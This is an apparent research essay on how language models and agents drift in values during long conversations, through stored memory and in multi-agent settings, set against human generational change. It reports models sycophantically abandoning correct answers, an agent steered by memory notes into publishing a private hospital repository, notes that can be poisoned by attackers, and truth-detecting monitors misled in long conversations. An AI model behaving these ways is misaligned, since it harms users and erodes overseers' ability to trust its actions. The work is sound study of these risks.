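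To measure how far a different partner pulls a model from its usual endpoint, they calculated

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

Here s_A is where model A ends when it talks to itself, s_B is where model B ends when it talks to itself, and m is where A ends when it talks to B. An α of 0 means A has not moved towards B's usual endpoint, and an α of 1 means it has moved the whole distance. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, had the highest average α of any model, 0.67. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, 0.27, and it pulled its partners towards itself, so that they took up its habit of commenting on the conversation.

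Models that came to use similar language did not always come to agree. Ko and Geiping asked each model after every turn how strongly it supported the proposal under debate. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards the middle, and some GPT models that had to oppose a proposal came to favour it. Grok 4.1 kept its strong support to the end, even when its messages came to resemble its partner's. A change in how a model talks is therefore weak evidence that its position has changed.

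The best-known endpoint of this kind is the "spiritual bliss" state. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, more than 90 percent of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual thanks and ended in symbols with few words. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the same progression in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual or symbolic stages in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach them. The two Claude models differed despite being released within weeks of each other, so a model's maker is a poor guide to where its conversations end.

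### New values, deference or role-play

These results have at least three possible explanations. The model may have temporarily come to act on a different value, it may have given in to whoever was arguing with it, or it may have been playing a role that the conversation suggested.

Researchers call excessive deference to users sycophancy, and they usually attribute it to training that rewards answers people like. If deference is the full explanation, GPT-5 gave the other side's answer in Geng and colleagues' test because someone kept pressing for it. *Not One Belief* (2026) provides some evidence for this. When a user challenged a correct answer without giving a reason, models often switched to a wrong one, but the same kind of challenge did not lead them to correct their mistakes. If the challenge had made the models reconsider, it should have corrected some wrong answers too.

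Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, doubt that the wish to please explains most sycophancy. They gave four recent models factual multiple-choice questions, with a claim in the prompt that supported a wrong answer. The models followed such claims whether they came from the user, an expert or a reference work, and more often when the source seemed reliable. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's. The user's mistaken belief moved the models about as much when they were told that only a private grader would read their reply.

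On this account, deference is one result of a more general readiness to revise answers in response to new text. Claude Opus 5 took up the user's suggestion much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21 versus 78 percent of the time), but it also took up a trustworthy source's suggestion much less often (27 versus 98 percent), and half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct. When Shapira and colleagues set to zero a small number of weights that supported sycophancy in models with downloadable weights, the models also became less responsive to good corrections. A developer who trains a model never to change its position in a long conversation may therefore get one that ignores good evidence.

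The same difficulty affects the measurement of shifts. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, criticises an earlier test for counting every changed answer as giving in, even when the change is justified. Geng and colleagues' measure also counts every change, whether the argument behind it was good or bad. Their reading results, where the shifts were mostly smaller, are less likely to reflect deference because nobody was arguing with the model.

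The strongest evidence for role-play comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at Google DeepMind, found a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to general questions. After they placed a conversation about AI consciousness in the context, the model's accuracy on questions about whether it was conscious fell from 86 to 36 percent by the researchers' answer key, and its activations placed the false answers on the "true" side. After a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras in which the model described itself as a god, its accuracy on questions about that subject fell from 78 percent to zero. In both cases, its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99 to 95 percent.

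Most of these conversations were scripts from elsewhere that the researchers had pasted in, and they had much the same effect as conversations Gemma produced itself. In another script, two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, and the activations switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories, presented plainly as stories, changed the activations much less. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model adapts to the part it is playing, since a change of belief would be unlikely to reverse at every turn.

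That is a good reason not to call such a shift a new belief, but the shift can still do harm. If a conversation suggests only one role, nothing switches the model back, and the user gets the character's answers. The same evidence also implies that internal monitoring is harder, because a detector trained to recognise falsehood in short exchanges could misread the same model in a long one.

Geng and colleagues' figures for behaviour come closest of these results to value drift, because they concern choices of action. But they don't show whether the change would extend to many unrelated requests.

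### When the conversation ends

A new conversation that does not contain the old text starts from the original state, because nothing remains of h. Even if GPT-5 changed most of its answers in a debate, in a new conversation it is as likely to give its first answer as it was before. The change can carry over only through lasting memory.

A model with frozen weights starts afresh in each conversation, but adults cannot. The mothers in the Detroit study kept living with whatever had changed their minds about childless couples, and they carried its effects into the next interview. Between conversations, the model fits Kiley and Vaisey's settled dispositions model, since every temporary influence wears off. Within one conversation, it is closer to their active updating model, because each answer stays in the context and can affect the next. The human changes that matter for the argument about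 drift, such as the rise in acceptance of same-sex relations, lasted from one interview to the next, whereas a model's change ends with the conversation.

People who change their minds talk to one another, so a new view can spread through a population. Thousands of conversations with the same model can run at once, but each starts from the same point without information from the others, so a change in one does not spread. The model's answers could still shift overall if many users brought similar text. For example, if more people in distress turned to a chatbot, more conversations would move away from the assistant's usual character, even though the weights were the same.

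A shift that would vanish in a new conversation can persist when an agent works for days in a single session, because the agent keeps the same history. Compaction did not reliably restore the agent's original manner. The agent may take thousands of actions in that time, and the shift can affect every one of them.

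## Agents with frozen weights and lasting memory, alone and in groups

An agent with lasting memory can draw on notes from earlier conversations. If those notes record a shift, such as a view the model came to during a long argument, the shift can outlast that conversation.

### The memory loop

The process runs in a cycle:

1. The software that runs the agent puts the stored notes and a new task into the model's context.
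2. The model carries out the task.
3. The model writes a summary of what happened.
4. The software adds the summary to the stored notes, or the model merges the two, and the next session starts from the result.

In the notation used earlier,

a_t = f_w(m_t, q_t)

m_{t+1} = g_w(m_t, q_t, a_t)

Here m_t is the agent's notes at the start of session t, q_t is the task, and a_t is the agent's action. The function g_w is the same model writing notes instead of acting. The weights w are the same in every session, but the action in the tenth session depends on the nine before it because each of them affected the notes.

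Suppose a user asks an agent to find a cheap hotel for a weekend away, and the agent notes that the user "prefers cheap hotels". Before a business trip, it reads the note and offers only budget hotels. The user is in a hurry and takes one, and the agent then writes that the user "is careful with money". Months later, it picks the cheapest supplier for the user's firm. In small steps, the agent has adopted a rule of choosing the cheapest option, which the user never asked for.

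Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, identify three places where errors can enter such a loop. The agent may store something false, perhaps planted by an attacker, distort a note while merging or shortening it, or retrieve a note that is out of date or contradicts another. A mistake in the notes can affect every later session, whereas a mistake in looking something up in a fixed database affects one answer. The paper proposes safeguards, but it is conceptual and reports no experiment.

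### How repeated summarising changes the notes

Some systems keep one running summary and have the model merge each new piece of information into it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, reports that this method often made summaries inconsistent or changed their meaning. If each rewrite has a 90 percent chance of keeping a qualification such as "for this trip only", the qualification has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten rewrites (0.9 to the tenth power).

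Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 notes that models had written about long conversations. They compared each note with the passages it cited and with other passages from earlier in the conversations. Between 17 and 21 percent had no adequate support in either. In one conversation, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends. The note recorded that she was already building the academy and that her friends supported the effort.

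They then followed notes through repeated rounds of rewriting and counted two kinds of error. One was a change in when something happened, and the other was a change in whether it was planned, uncertain or done. The table gives the percentage of notes with each error.

| | Timing, first version | Timing, round 4 | Certainty, first version | Certainty, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.4 | 69.7 | 15.8 | 78.1 |
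| Qwen | 7.0 | 91.1 | 12.0 | 92.6 |

Rewriting may not have caused the whole rise, because the notes in each round also differed in other ways, such as how many passages they cited. But the errors did affect later answers. When the researchers gave a model a distorted note instead of a correct one, it failed 84 to 93 percentage points more often on questions about that information.

Having another model check each note before storing it helped only a little. Depending on the model and the method, the checkers accepted 59 to 89 percent of the unsupported notes. Stricter checking excluded valid notes. When Liu and Zhao asked Gemma to verify four additional true details, the share of valid notes it accepted fell from 93 to 3 percent.

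A system can also keep every version of a note instead of overwriting it. *TrajWiki* (2026) describes one such system and measures how similar the versions are in meaning. Each version stayed close to the one before, but in longer histories the first and latest versions were less alike. Most histories were still fairly coherent, and only a small fraction showed possible drift. However, a person who compared each version only with the one before could approve every change and miss how much the note had changed overall.

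### Notes about a user that affect unrelated work

Even accurate notes can affect the priorities an agent acts on. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether notes on someone's private life would change how an agent did that person's professional work. In one of their examples, the agent's notes record that the user skims novels. When the user asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue into a live system, it chooses a "quick" check of the data instead of a "comprehensive" one.

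The researchers wrote 105 scenarios in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Each had five or six notes showing a personal trait, such as impatience or thrift, and an equal number of neutral notes of similar length and detail. Eight models handled each scenario five times with the trait notes, five times with the neutral notes and five times with no notes. They then counted how many of the important settings in the agent's tool call (its instruction to another program) were worse than in the run without notes.

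With neutral notes, 5 to 12 percent of those settings got worse, depending on the model. With trait notes, 38 to 83 percent did.

These figures do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because an automated process revised each scenario over four attempts to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible. Some of the effect came from shared wording, as when a note about quick reading precedes a setting called "quick". When Dabas and colleagues swapped notes between scenarios to remove the overlap, the effect relative to neutral notes fell from 74 to 63 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 43 to 18 for GPT-5.4.

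The effect remained when three widely used memory programs selected what to store and retrieve. These programs often dropped the personal setting and kept the preference as a general rule, much as the hotel note became a rule about suppliers. The researchers scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged 608 as vulnerable. They produced the effect in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. In one test, an agent made public a hospital-related code repository that should have stayed private.

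Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFTLENS*, looked for a similar effect on reasoning. They chose 422 questions about careers, ethics, money and everyday dilemmas that have no single right answer and do not depend on who is asking. Four models answered each question on its own and again after a short statement about the user, such as their age, occupation or a disability. Another model labelled each reasoning step by the kind of value it appealed to, such as preventing harm or getting a task done.

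The researchers aligned the two sequences of labels to minimize mismatches, then divided the number of mismatches by the length of the longer sequence. For example, if a model's reasoning is labeled "protective, protective, practical" without the statement and "protective, personal, personal" with it, two of the three steps differ, so the score is 2/3. Because a model's reasoning varies even when the prompt stays the same, they compared each score with that ordinary variation.

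Meaningless filler before the question made no significant difference, while a statement about a major life event, such as a bereavement, raised the score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 78 percent. Personal details had an intermediate effect. Every category of detail shifted the reasoning of all four models beyond ordinary variation, and statements about being transgender or disabled usually had some of the largest effects. The final answers often remained plausible, though people rated them as less helpful. Further training reduced but did not remove the effect.

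A change in the reasons a model gives is weaker evidence of changed values than a change in what it does, and a model rather than a person labelled the reasons. In both studies, the researchers supplied the personal information. The results show that notes can change an agent's priorities even when the notes should have no bearing on them. They do not show how far those priorities would shift if the agent wrote its own notes for months.

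### Restoring an agent's self-description

Some agents load a file describing their character into every session. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether undoing a change to this file would also undo the change in behaviour. The original description asked for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and the edited one asked for brief, decisive answers with few caveats.

Under the edited description, the agent dealt with a series of users who preferred speed and confidence, and it decided what to store about them. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory. The agent answered five difficult workplace questions, such as whether to install a security update without full information. Another model scored how decisive the answers were and how well they fitted the description in use at the time.

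| Condition | Decisive style | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Restoring the description did not restore the behaviour. Tallam measures the part that remained as

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

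About two-thirds of the shift remained, although the self-description showed the original text. Readers could also inspect the stored notes, but they could not easily tell how strongly the notes would influence later decisions.

The experiment used only five questions and one family of models, with GPT-4.1 mini giving the answers and GPT-4.1 scoring them. Tallam presents it as a narrow proof of concept. It did not test an agent with the original description on the same impatient users, so the edited description may have influenced what the agent stored, or the agent may simply have remembered that its users wanted quick answers. Following a user's known wishes would be ordinary use of information, though applying them to a risky security decision might not be.

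The remaining shift depended entirely on the notes. If Tallam had deleted them too, the agent would have had the same weights and context as in the first condition, so its behaviour would have gone back to the starting point.

### A simulated society with values from real people

When agents talk to one another, one agent's output becomes part of another's context and may then enter its notes. A change could therefore spread through a group, which can't happen between separate conversations with the same model. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) is the largest test of this with human value profiles.

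The researchers based 1,238 characters on real people from eight cultural regions who had answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. Each character's prompt gave their age, country, work, religion and family situation. It also placed them high, medium or low on each of the survey's two axes, which run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. The researchers randomly varied how persuasive each character was in conversation and how open they were to other people's arguments.

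The characters belonged to five occupational groups, such as students or farm workers, and talked in pairs about topics that concerned their group. The 15 topics included limits on water for farmers, the cost of university and the retirement age. Before each reply, the model playing a character judged the other character's values and considered whether to adjust its own. After each conversation, the model summarized the arguments, any change of position and the likely effect on the character's values. The prompt for every later conversation included this summary and the character's earlier ones.

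Atif and colleagues ran the simulation separately with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model. The characters held about 3,900 conversations, and each character took part in six on average. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the conversations and placed each character on the two axes, once based on its first two conversations and once based on all of them. Under the strict rule, a character whose assigned value was traditional had to sound clearly traditional. Under the lenient rule, sounding balanced was enough.

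| Percentage of characters | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed assigned values at the start, strict | 44.2 | 44.6 | 32.1 |
| Expressed assigned values at the start, lenient | 52.5 | 47.5 | 37.1 |
| Drifted later, strict | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Drifted later, lenient | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Under the strict rule, more than half of the characters failed to express their assigned values in the first two conversations, regardless of which model played them. Only about 2 to 6 percent drifted afterwards. Atif and colleagues suggest that a description in the prompt is often too weak to override tendencies the models acquired in training.

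Characters with a persuasive style had three to five times the odds of failing to express their values. The researchers think an instruction to persuade may lead a model to use whatever arguments sound best, including ones its character would not make.

To test whether the personal details were interfering, the researchers repeated the simulation with 82 characters who had assigned values but no age, country or occupation. By the strict rule, the share expressing their values at the start rose to 71 percent for GPT-4o and 68 percent for Gemini, but only to 39 percent for Gemma. Drift was slightly more common than before, at 3.7 to 8.5 percent, but that is only three to seven characters.

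### Where the simulated population ended up

The population moved towards traditional and survival values. Based on the survey answers, 10.3 percent of the characters started at the traditional end of one axis and the survival end of the other. By the end, that share was 18.4 percent with GPT-4o, 37.2 percent with Gemini and 39.2 percent with Gemma. The share with balanced positions on both axes fell from 19.8 percent to 13.0, 7.7 and 6.6 percent, respectively. Some combinations that were rare in the survey, such as secular and survival values together, also became more common.

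Most of this shift happened at the start. With Gemma, the traditional and survival group grew by 29 percentage points, but only 6.4 percent of all characters drifted after their first two conversations. The rest of the growth must have come from characters who already sounded different from their survey profiles when they began talking.

This shift is the opposite of the human trend reported by the World Values Survey, in which populations become more secular and self-expressive as they grow richer. But the simulation included nothing like rising incomes or new generations. The topics may explain part of the shift, since crop prices, unemployment benefits and pensions give anyone reason to talk about economic security. Atif and colleagues see a general tendency for the models to frame such subjects in terms of survival.

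Two design choices may partly explain the low drift figures. Every prompt restated the character's assigned values and reminded the model that values are deeply ingrained and take time to change. The judging model also assessed the first two conversations and the whole history, which included those two, in a single reply.

Errors by the judging model could have made the results too high or too low. On a sample of 40 conversations, its agreement with two human readers was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It agreed much more with one reader (0.67) than with the other (0.35). Atif and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as approximate. The gap between the failures at the start and the later drift is much more reliable, because it was large for all three models.

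### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. It works much like the discussion site Reddit, except that agents write the posts and comments and cast the votes while people watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. By default, the agent downloads instructions from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follows them, which usually means reading recent posts and perhaps writing something.

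*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether the agents influenced one another by comparing the meaning of the earlier and later halves of each agent's posts. Most agents changed only modestly, and the most active changed least. Those that changed moved in different directions, and on average their posts came no closer to the site's typical content.

Li and colleagues then tested whether votes affected what agents wrote next. They divided each agent's posts into batches of ten and checked whether the next batch resembled the most popular posts of the previous one more than the least popular. It did not, and the results looked the same when they shuffled the votes at random. They also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning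 to that post than the earlier ones. The result was much the same for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

Votes and comments did not noticeably change what an agent wrote. The researchers call this "interaction without influence" and conclude that an agent's writing seems to depend on its underlying model or first prompt.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found little conversation in 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. More than 91 percent of post authors never returned to the discussions they started. About 65 percent of comments neither supported nor disputed the post they appeared under.

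The agents did respond to changes in Moltbook's instructions. They mostly ignored the site operators' advice to upvote good posts until it became an explicit step in the list they followed every half hour. A redesign of that list in March halved daily posts. Survey researchers would call this a period effect. It came from the people who wrote the instructions and did not require the agents to persuade one another.

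*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from 148,000 agents that they did respond to one another. Agents tended to post more after their most popular post, especially if they were popular in general. Their posts also became less like their profile descriptions, which the researchers interpret as drift in response to rewards.

Timing could also explain the result. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that comments peaked in early February and that posts surged about a week later, after the instructions had changed. An agent whose most popular post came from the busy early days would have written more posts afterwards even if the votes had no effect. In addition, more than half of the posts in Feng and colleagues' data were near-identical entries in a scheme for creating digital tokens, which had nothing to do with most agents' profiles.

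The agents hardly acted in line with their profiles even at the start. Feng and colleagues set a similarity threshold that only 5 percent of random pairings of posts and profiles would exceed, and 5.8 percent of posts exceeded it when compared with their own agent's profile. Average similarity across posts and comments fell from 0.51 on an agent's first day to 0.48 after a week, compared with 0.49 for a typical random pairing.

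Their evidence of immediate reactions is stronger. In communities that had nothing to do with digital tokens, 34 percent of the posts about the token scheme were complaints. Hostility early in a discussion also made later hostility more likely. These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because an agent can react to a post while the post is in its context and then write as before in the next session.

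The agents could have a lasting influence on each other only if they kept notes on what they read. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that Moltbook agents have no lasting memory between sessions, whereas Li and colleagues list memory as one of the platform's features. Owners can set up their OpenClaw agents differently, and the public posts do not show what each agent stores. If most agents kept no notes about their discussions, we would expect no lasting influence, because their weights are frozen and they start with a fresh context every half hour. Its absence would then be weak evidence about agents that do keep notes.

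## What in a human being corresponds to the weights

An agent with frozen weights and no notes starts every new session from the same point. Whether human generations are evidence about such an agent depends on what in a person corresponds to the weights. Writers on AI have proposed the genome and the brain, and the brain can be used in the comparison in two ways.

| | Genome as weights | Genome as training code | Adult brain as weights |
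|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The genome | Connections in the brain | Connections in the brain at adulthood |
| Training | Natural selection | Everything a person learns | Childhood and youth |
| Context | Upbringing, culture and later life | Whatever the person has in mind at the moment | Adult life |
| A new generation | The same model in a new context | A newly trained model | A newly trained model |
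| Change that counts as drift after release | All of it | None of it | Change in people already adult |

All, none or about 58 percent of the rise in American acceptance of same-sex relations since 1973 counts as the equivalent of drift after a model's release, depending on what in a human being we treat as the weights.

### The genome as the weights

A person's genes stay the same for life, as a model's weights do after release, and a long process of trial and error shaped both. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) compares the genome to a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that compresses each example, such as a photograph of a face, into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the example from the list. It proposes that the genome is itself a compressed network, that evolution sets its weights, and that the growth of the embryo decodes them into a body.

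Even in this proposal, the genome produces an organism that needs years of learning before it has opinions. A newborn has a complete genome but no position on gun control or abortion. GPT-5, by contrast, could answer Geng and colleagues' survey questions before it had read any of their political texts, so its weights already contained positions on both issues.

The genome is also a poor match for the weights in size. DNA has four letters, so each takes two bits to record, and the three billion letters of the human genome come to about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. *Lost in translation* likens this to the capacity of an old compact disc and contrasts it with the roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. Recording one bit per connection would take about 17,000 times as much storage as the genome has. The true gap is probably larger, because much of the genome has nothing to do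 with the brain and a connection can hold more than one bit.

The weights of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3 take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly 190 times the size of the genome. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel concluded that a model's weights correspond to a brain, which does not exist in the sperm or the egg and has to grow. Size alone does not prove this, since some language models are small enough to fit on a compact disc. A stronger reason is that training stores what a model learns in its weights, whereas people don't store what they learn in their genes.

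Patel's guest, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, offered newborn zebras as evidence that genes carry some knowledge. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, which it can hardly have learned. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour is also innate. The genome cannot list every connection in the brain, so it must carry compressed rules for wiring a brain that already works or learns very fast. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck.

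In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether so much compression is possible. They used small networks to generate the weights of much larger ones. The small networks held at most a few hundredths as much information as the large ones, but before any training the large networks could perform almost as well as fully trained networks.

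So the genome may work somewhat like weights for behaviour that is ready at birth, including some things close to values, such as a monkey's fear of snakes. But the things that changed between generations were churchgoing, acceptance of same-sex marriage and the number of children people consider ideal, and none of these is ready at birth.

The other half of this mapping, culture as context, also has a problem. In the simulation by Atif and colleagues, more than half of the characters failed at the outset to express the values their prompts assigned to them. A prompt describing a traditional upbringing evidently shapes a model much less than a traditional upbringing shapes a child.

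### The genome as training code

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to inform AI safety, compares a human being to a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The genome corresponds to the code that a programmer writes to train the network, a person's lifetime of learning to the training, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained player. Evolution corresponds at most to the researchers' search for a few good settings, such as how large each adjustment to the weights should be.

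*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a 1991 algorithm in which simulated evolution sets the starting weights of two networks, one that chooses actions and one that judges their results. During an agent's life, learning adjusts the acting network while the judging network stays fixed. The judging network is a reasonable stand-in for pain, hunger and the pleasure of company. An agent born into a new world would inherit the same standards but could learn quite different ways to meet them.

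Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) gives the fullest argument for this mapping. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so only genes carry information to the next generation. Human parents pass on some of what they learned, though Pope supposes that only one part in 10,000 survives. Since he counts 1.2 billion brain updates and one step of evolution per generation, culture would still accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes.

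That figure depends on a guess about how much survives and on the assumption that a brain update is worth at least as much as a step of evolution. Measured changes give a smaller ratio. Genes would have needed between about 700 and 21,000 years, at the speeds of selection found in modern Iceland and in ancient DNA, to produce the rise in American acceptance of same-sex relations between 1990 and 2018. Attitudes moved roughly 25 to 750 times faster than genes could have moved them, although this ratio and Pope's measure different things.

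Pope also argues that evolution could adjust only the genes, which set up a learner that formed its values from its own rewards and experiences. A developer, by contrast, adjusts the network's weights directly and many times over. To imitate evolution, a developer would have to train a learner from nothing for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to the code and start again. Pope thinks that nobody sane would do this, and that such a process predictably leads to a gap between what humans want and genetic fitness. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith does use evolution to think about AI goals, but he concedes part of the point, writing that the analogy would be closer if evolution had selected whole brains instead of "genomes-that-build-brains".

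Several human cases fit this mapping well. Later American cohorts are mostly less Christian than earlier ones, and views on abortion and euthanasia changed mostly with year of birth. A Korean woman born in 1935 and her granddaughter had much the same genes but grew up with different schools, incomes and advice about family size. One can describe them as two training runs of nearly the same code on different data. The Detroit mothers are harder to describe this way, since they were already adults when they changed their minds about childless couples. Pope would reply that they were still in training. That reply is consistent, but it means no change in human values, at any age, could count as drift after release.

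*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) doubts that any mapping can be complete, because humans inherit a drive to keep themselves alive and current AI has nothing like it. A model learns about values from text and human ratings, so it has "acquired preferences" and no inherent values. If so, a language model may have no counterpart to the inherited standards that limit how far a new generation departs from its parents, and its preferences could depend even more on its training than a person's do. Drift is still a question, however, because acquired preferences can guide actions too.

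### Learning within a lifetime as better evidence

Pope and Alex Turner conclude that anyone who wants to know how training produces values should study how individual people get theirs. They argue that human learning and AI training both change the system that does the thinking, while evolution changes only the instructions for building it. The genome also has very few adjustable parts compared with a brain or a large network, and the number of such parts strongly affects how a network learns. There are also billions of people, each with a slightly different brain and childhood, whereas the species evolved only once, in conditions nobody can observe.

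They also think evolution could not have made people care about genetic fitness. Selection can favour a trait only if some individuals have it and others do not. No ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so none could value it, and selection had no such trait to favour. People easily form concepts of food, dogs and other people, and they do come to value them. By the same reasoning, a model that reads about honesty throughout its training could form the concept and come to value honesty.

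Turner uses diamonds as an example. Some people care about real diamonds, so some sequence of events in the brain must lead from a person's genes and experiences to that value. Researchers don't know what the sequence is, but they know it exists, whereas they don't know whether most proposals for giving an AI a value would work.

In an early essay, Pope roughly estimated that human learning provides 60 percent of the evidence about how a training goal relates to the values it produces, evolution 4 percent, and other fields the rest. He later shifted much of the weight to experiments on neural networks. That seems right, because experiments such as those on long conversations and stored notes test a model's values directly.

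Pope does not claim that lifetime learning makes people do whatever brings the most reward. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure at the cost of a relative's life, because they already love the relative. Someone who grew up with dogs would probably want dogs to exist even after gaining enormous power. In both examples, values persist in a new environment, which counts against drift.

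The obvious objection is that people's values look stable partly because people can do so little. People have roughly equal power, which gives them reason to get along, and they treat much less powerful animals far worse. A person who could rewrite their own mind might not keep the values they started with. In the discussion of Turner's diamond example, one participant replied that no bird can lift a ton, yet aircraft rely on the same aerodynamics. This participant argued that until somebody can explain how people come to care about one another, nobody can say whether the same mechanism would work or fail in something much more powerful.

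### The designer who came back

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks the better comparison is also worrying. He makes the case with a story about Ev, a clever but not all-knowing designer who sets out about 100,000 years ago to build humans who will be good at passing on their genes. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and inborn drives, including an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests them in the Africa of the time, adjusts a few settings, finds that they do well, and leaves, returning in 2025.

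Ev finds people who care intensely about the position of Jupiter, and people who take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Others satisfy their taste for exploration by playing video games indoors, though she had meant it to send them over the next hill. Many use contraception. Byrnes argues that Ev wrote the drives and the learning method, so she knew the "training code" completely, and she still would not have predicted what people now want. Developers who choose an AI's rewards carefully could be similarly surprised.

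On this account, the surprise comes from people changing their own environment, not from a change in their genes or outside intervention. Byrnes attributes this to their combined ability to produce new ideas, pick out the ones that make sense, and build on them. Each round gives people new options, which lead to new wants, and the process has no obvious end. He expects Ev would be even more surprised if she came back in another 100,000 years.

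A reader of the essay replied that much had stayed the same. Humans avoided injury in ancient Africa and still do, although cars have replaced many of the old dangers. The reader argued that if developers did as well as Ev, their AIs might do wild and unexpected things but would not kill everyone, because training would have made not killing people a very high priority.

Whether Ev should be surprised depends on how specifically we describe what people want. People still want safety, company, respect and children, and even Koreans, who have the lowest birth rate in the world, say the ideal family has about two children. But very little has lasted of what Ev might have recorded in her notes, with each group keeping its rites and raising as many children as it could feed. The argument from pain is also weaker than it looks, because nerves signal injury directly to the brain in every generation,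 whatever people believe, and a rule against killing people has no such sensor. An AI would have to learn what counts as a person and what counts as killing, and its concept of a person might shift, as in Seth Herd's example of an agent that comes to count animals or AIs as people.

Byrnes's argument applies mainly to systems that keep learning. He writes that in current models accumulation can happen only in training and within a context window, which he considers far more limited than changes to the weights. Lasting memory loosens the limit somewhat, because a model with frozen weights can add a note today and build on it tomorrow. But the notes have to fit back into the context, and the model's underlying ability to interpret them does not improve.

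Byrnes also notes that people already live with this kind of uncertainty. Nobody knows what the next generation will choose, and most people are content to leave the future to it. A developer could in principle give AIs humanlike social instincts and then accept whatever they came to want on reflection. Byrnes calls this a cop-out, and he does not expect current training methods to produce such instincts by default.

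### The adult brain as the weights

The last mapping treats growing up as training and adult life as the period after release. An advantage of this mapping is that surveys can separate the two. Change that arrives with new cohorts counts as training, and change within cohorts counts as drift. In the United States, drift accounts for over half of the shift in attitudes toward same-sex relations and about half of the decline in Christian affiliation.

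Karpathy offers some support for the comparison by likening what a model learned in training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and its context to working memory. According to Patel, Llama 3's weights store about 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training text. While it reads a prompt, the model keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data per token, some 35 million times as much. This is why a chatbot answers questions about a book much better when the chapter is in its context.

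A released model therefore resembles an adult for about the length of one conversation. By the next morning, the adult's brain has changed physically in ways that affect everything that follows. Even severe amnesia does not stop these changes. Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form new conscious memories after an operation in 1953, had to be introduced repeatedly to researchers who had known him for years. Yet he got better from day to day at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised.

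A brain also has no release date. If a 19-year-old stops going to church, that could count as part of her training or as drift after release, depending on when we define training to end. Moving that point by five years would change the amount of drift.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in 2026 that pre-training, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text, lies somewhere between human evolution and human learning. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he also regards language models as blank slates in ways that humans are not. He places in-context learning between human short-term and long-term learning. If he is right, no single column of the table is correct, because pre-training does part of what evolution does for humans and part of what childhood does.

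The adult mapping is still the most useful of the three for a model with frozen weights, provided one remembers that adults change their views more slowly and keep the changes. In most of the panel surveys, no more than a few percent of adults lastingly changed their views in about two years. GPT-5 changed its answers to more than half of the disputed questions after a single debate, but none of the changes carried over to the next conversation.

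### Successive models as generations

The closest counterpart of a new human generation is a new model. When a developer releases a successor and users switch to it, the answers people receive can change even though no model's weights have changed. This is cohort replacement, but it takes months instead of decades. A successor trained from scratch usually has no weights in common with the old model, much as a child inherits none of the connections in its parents' brains.

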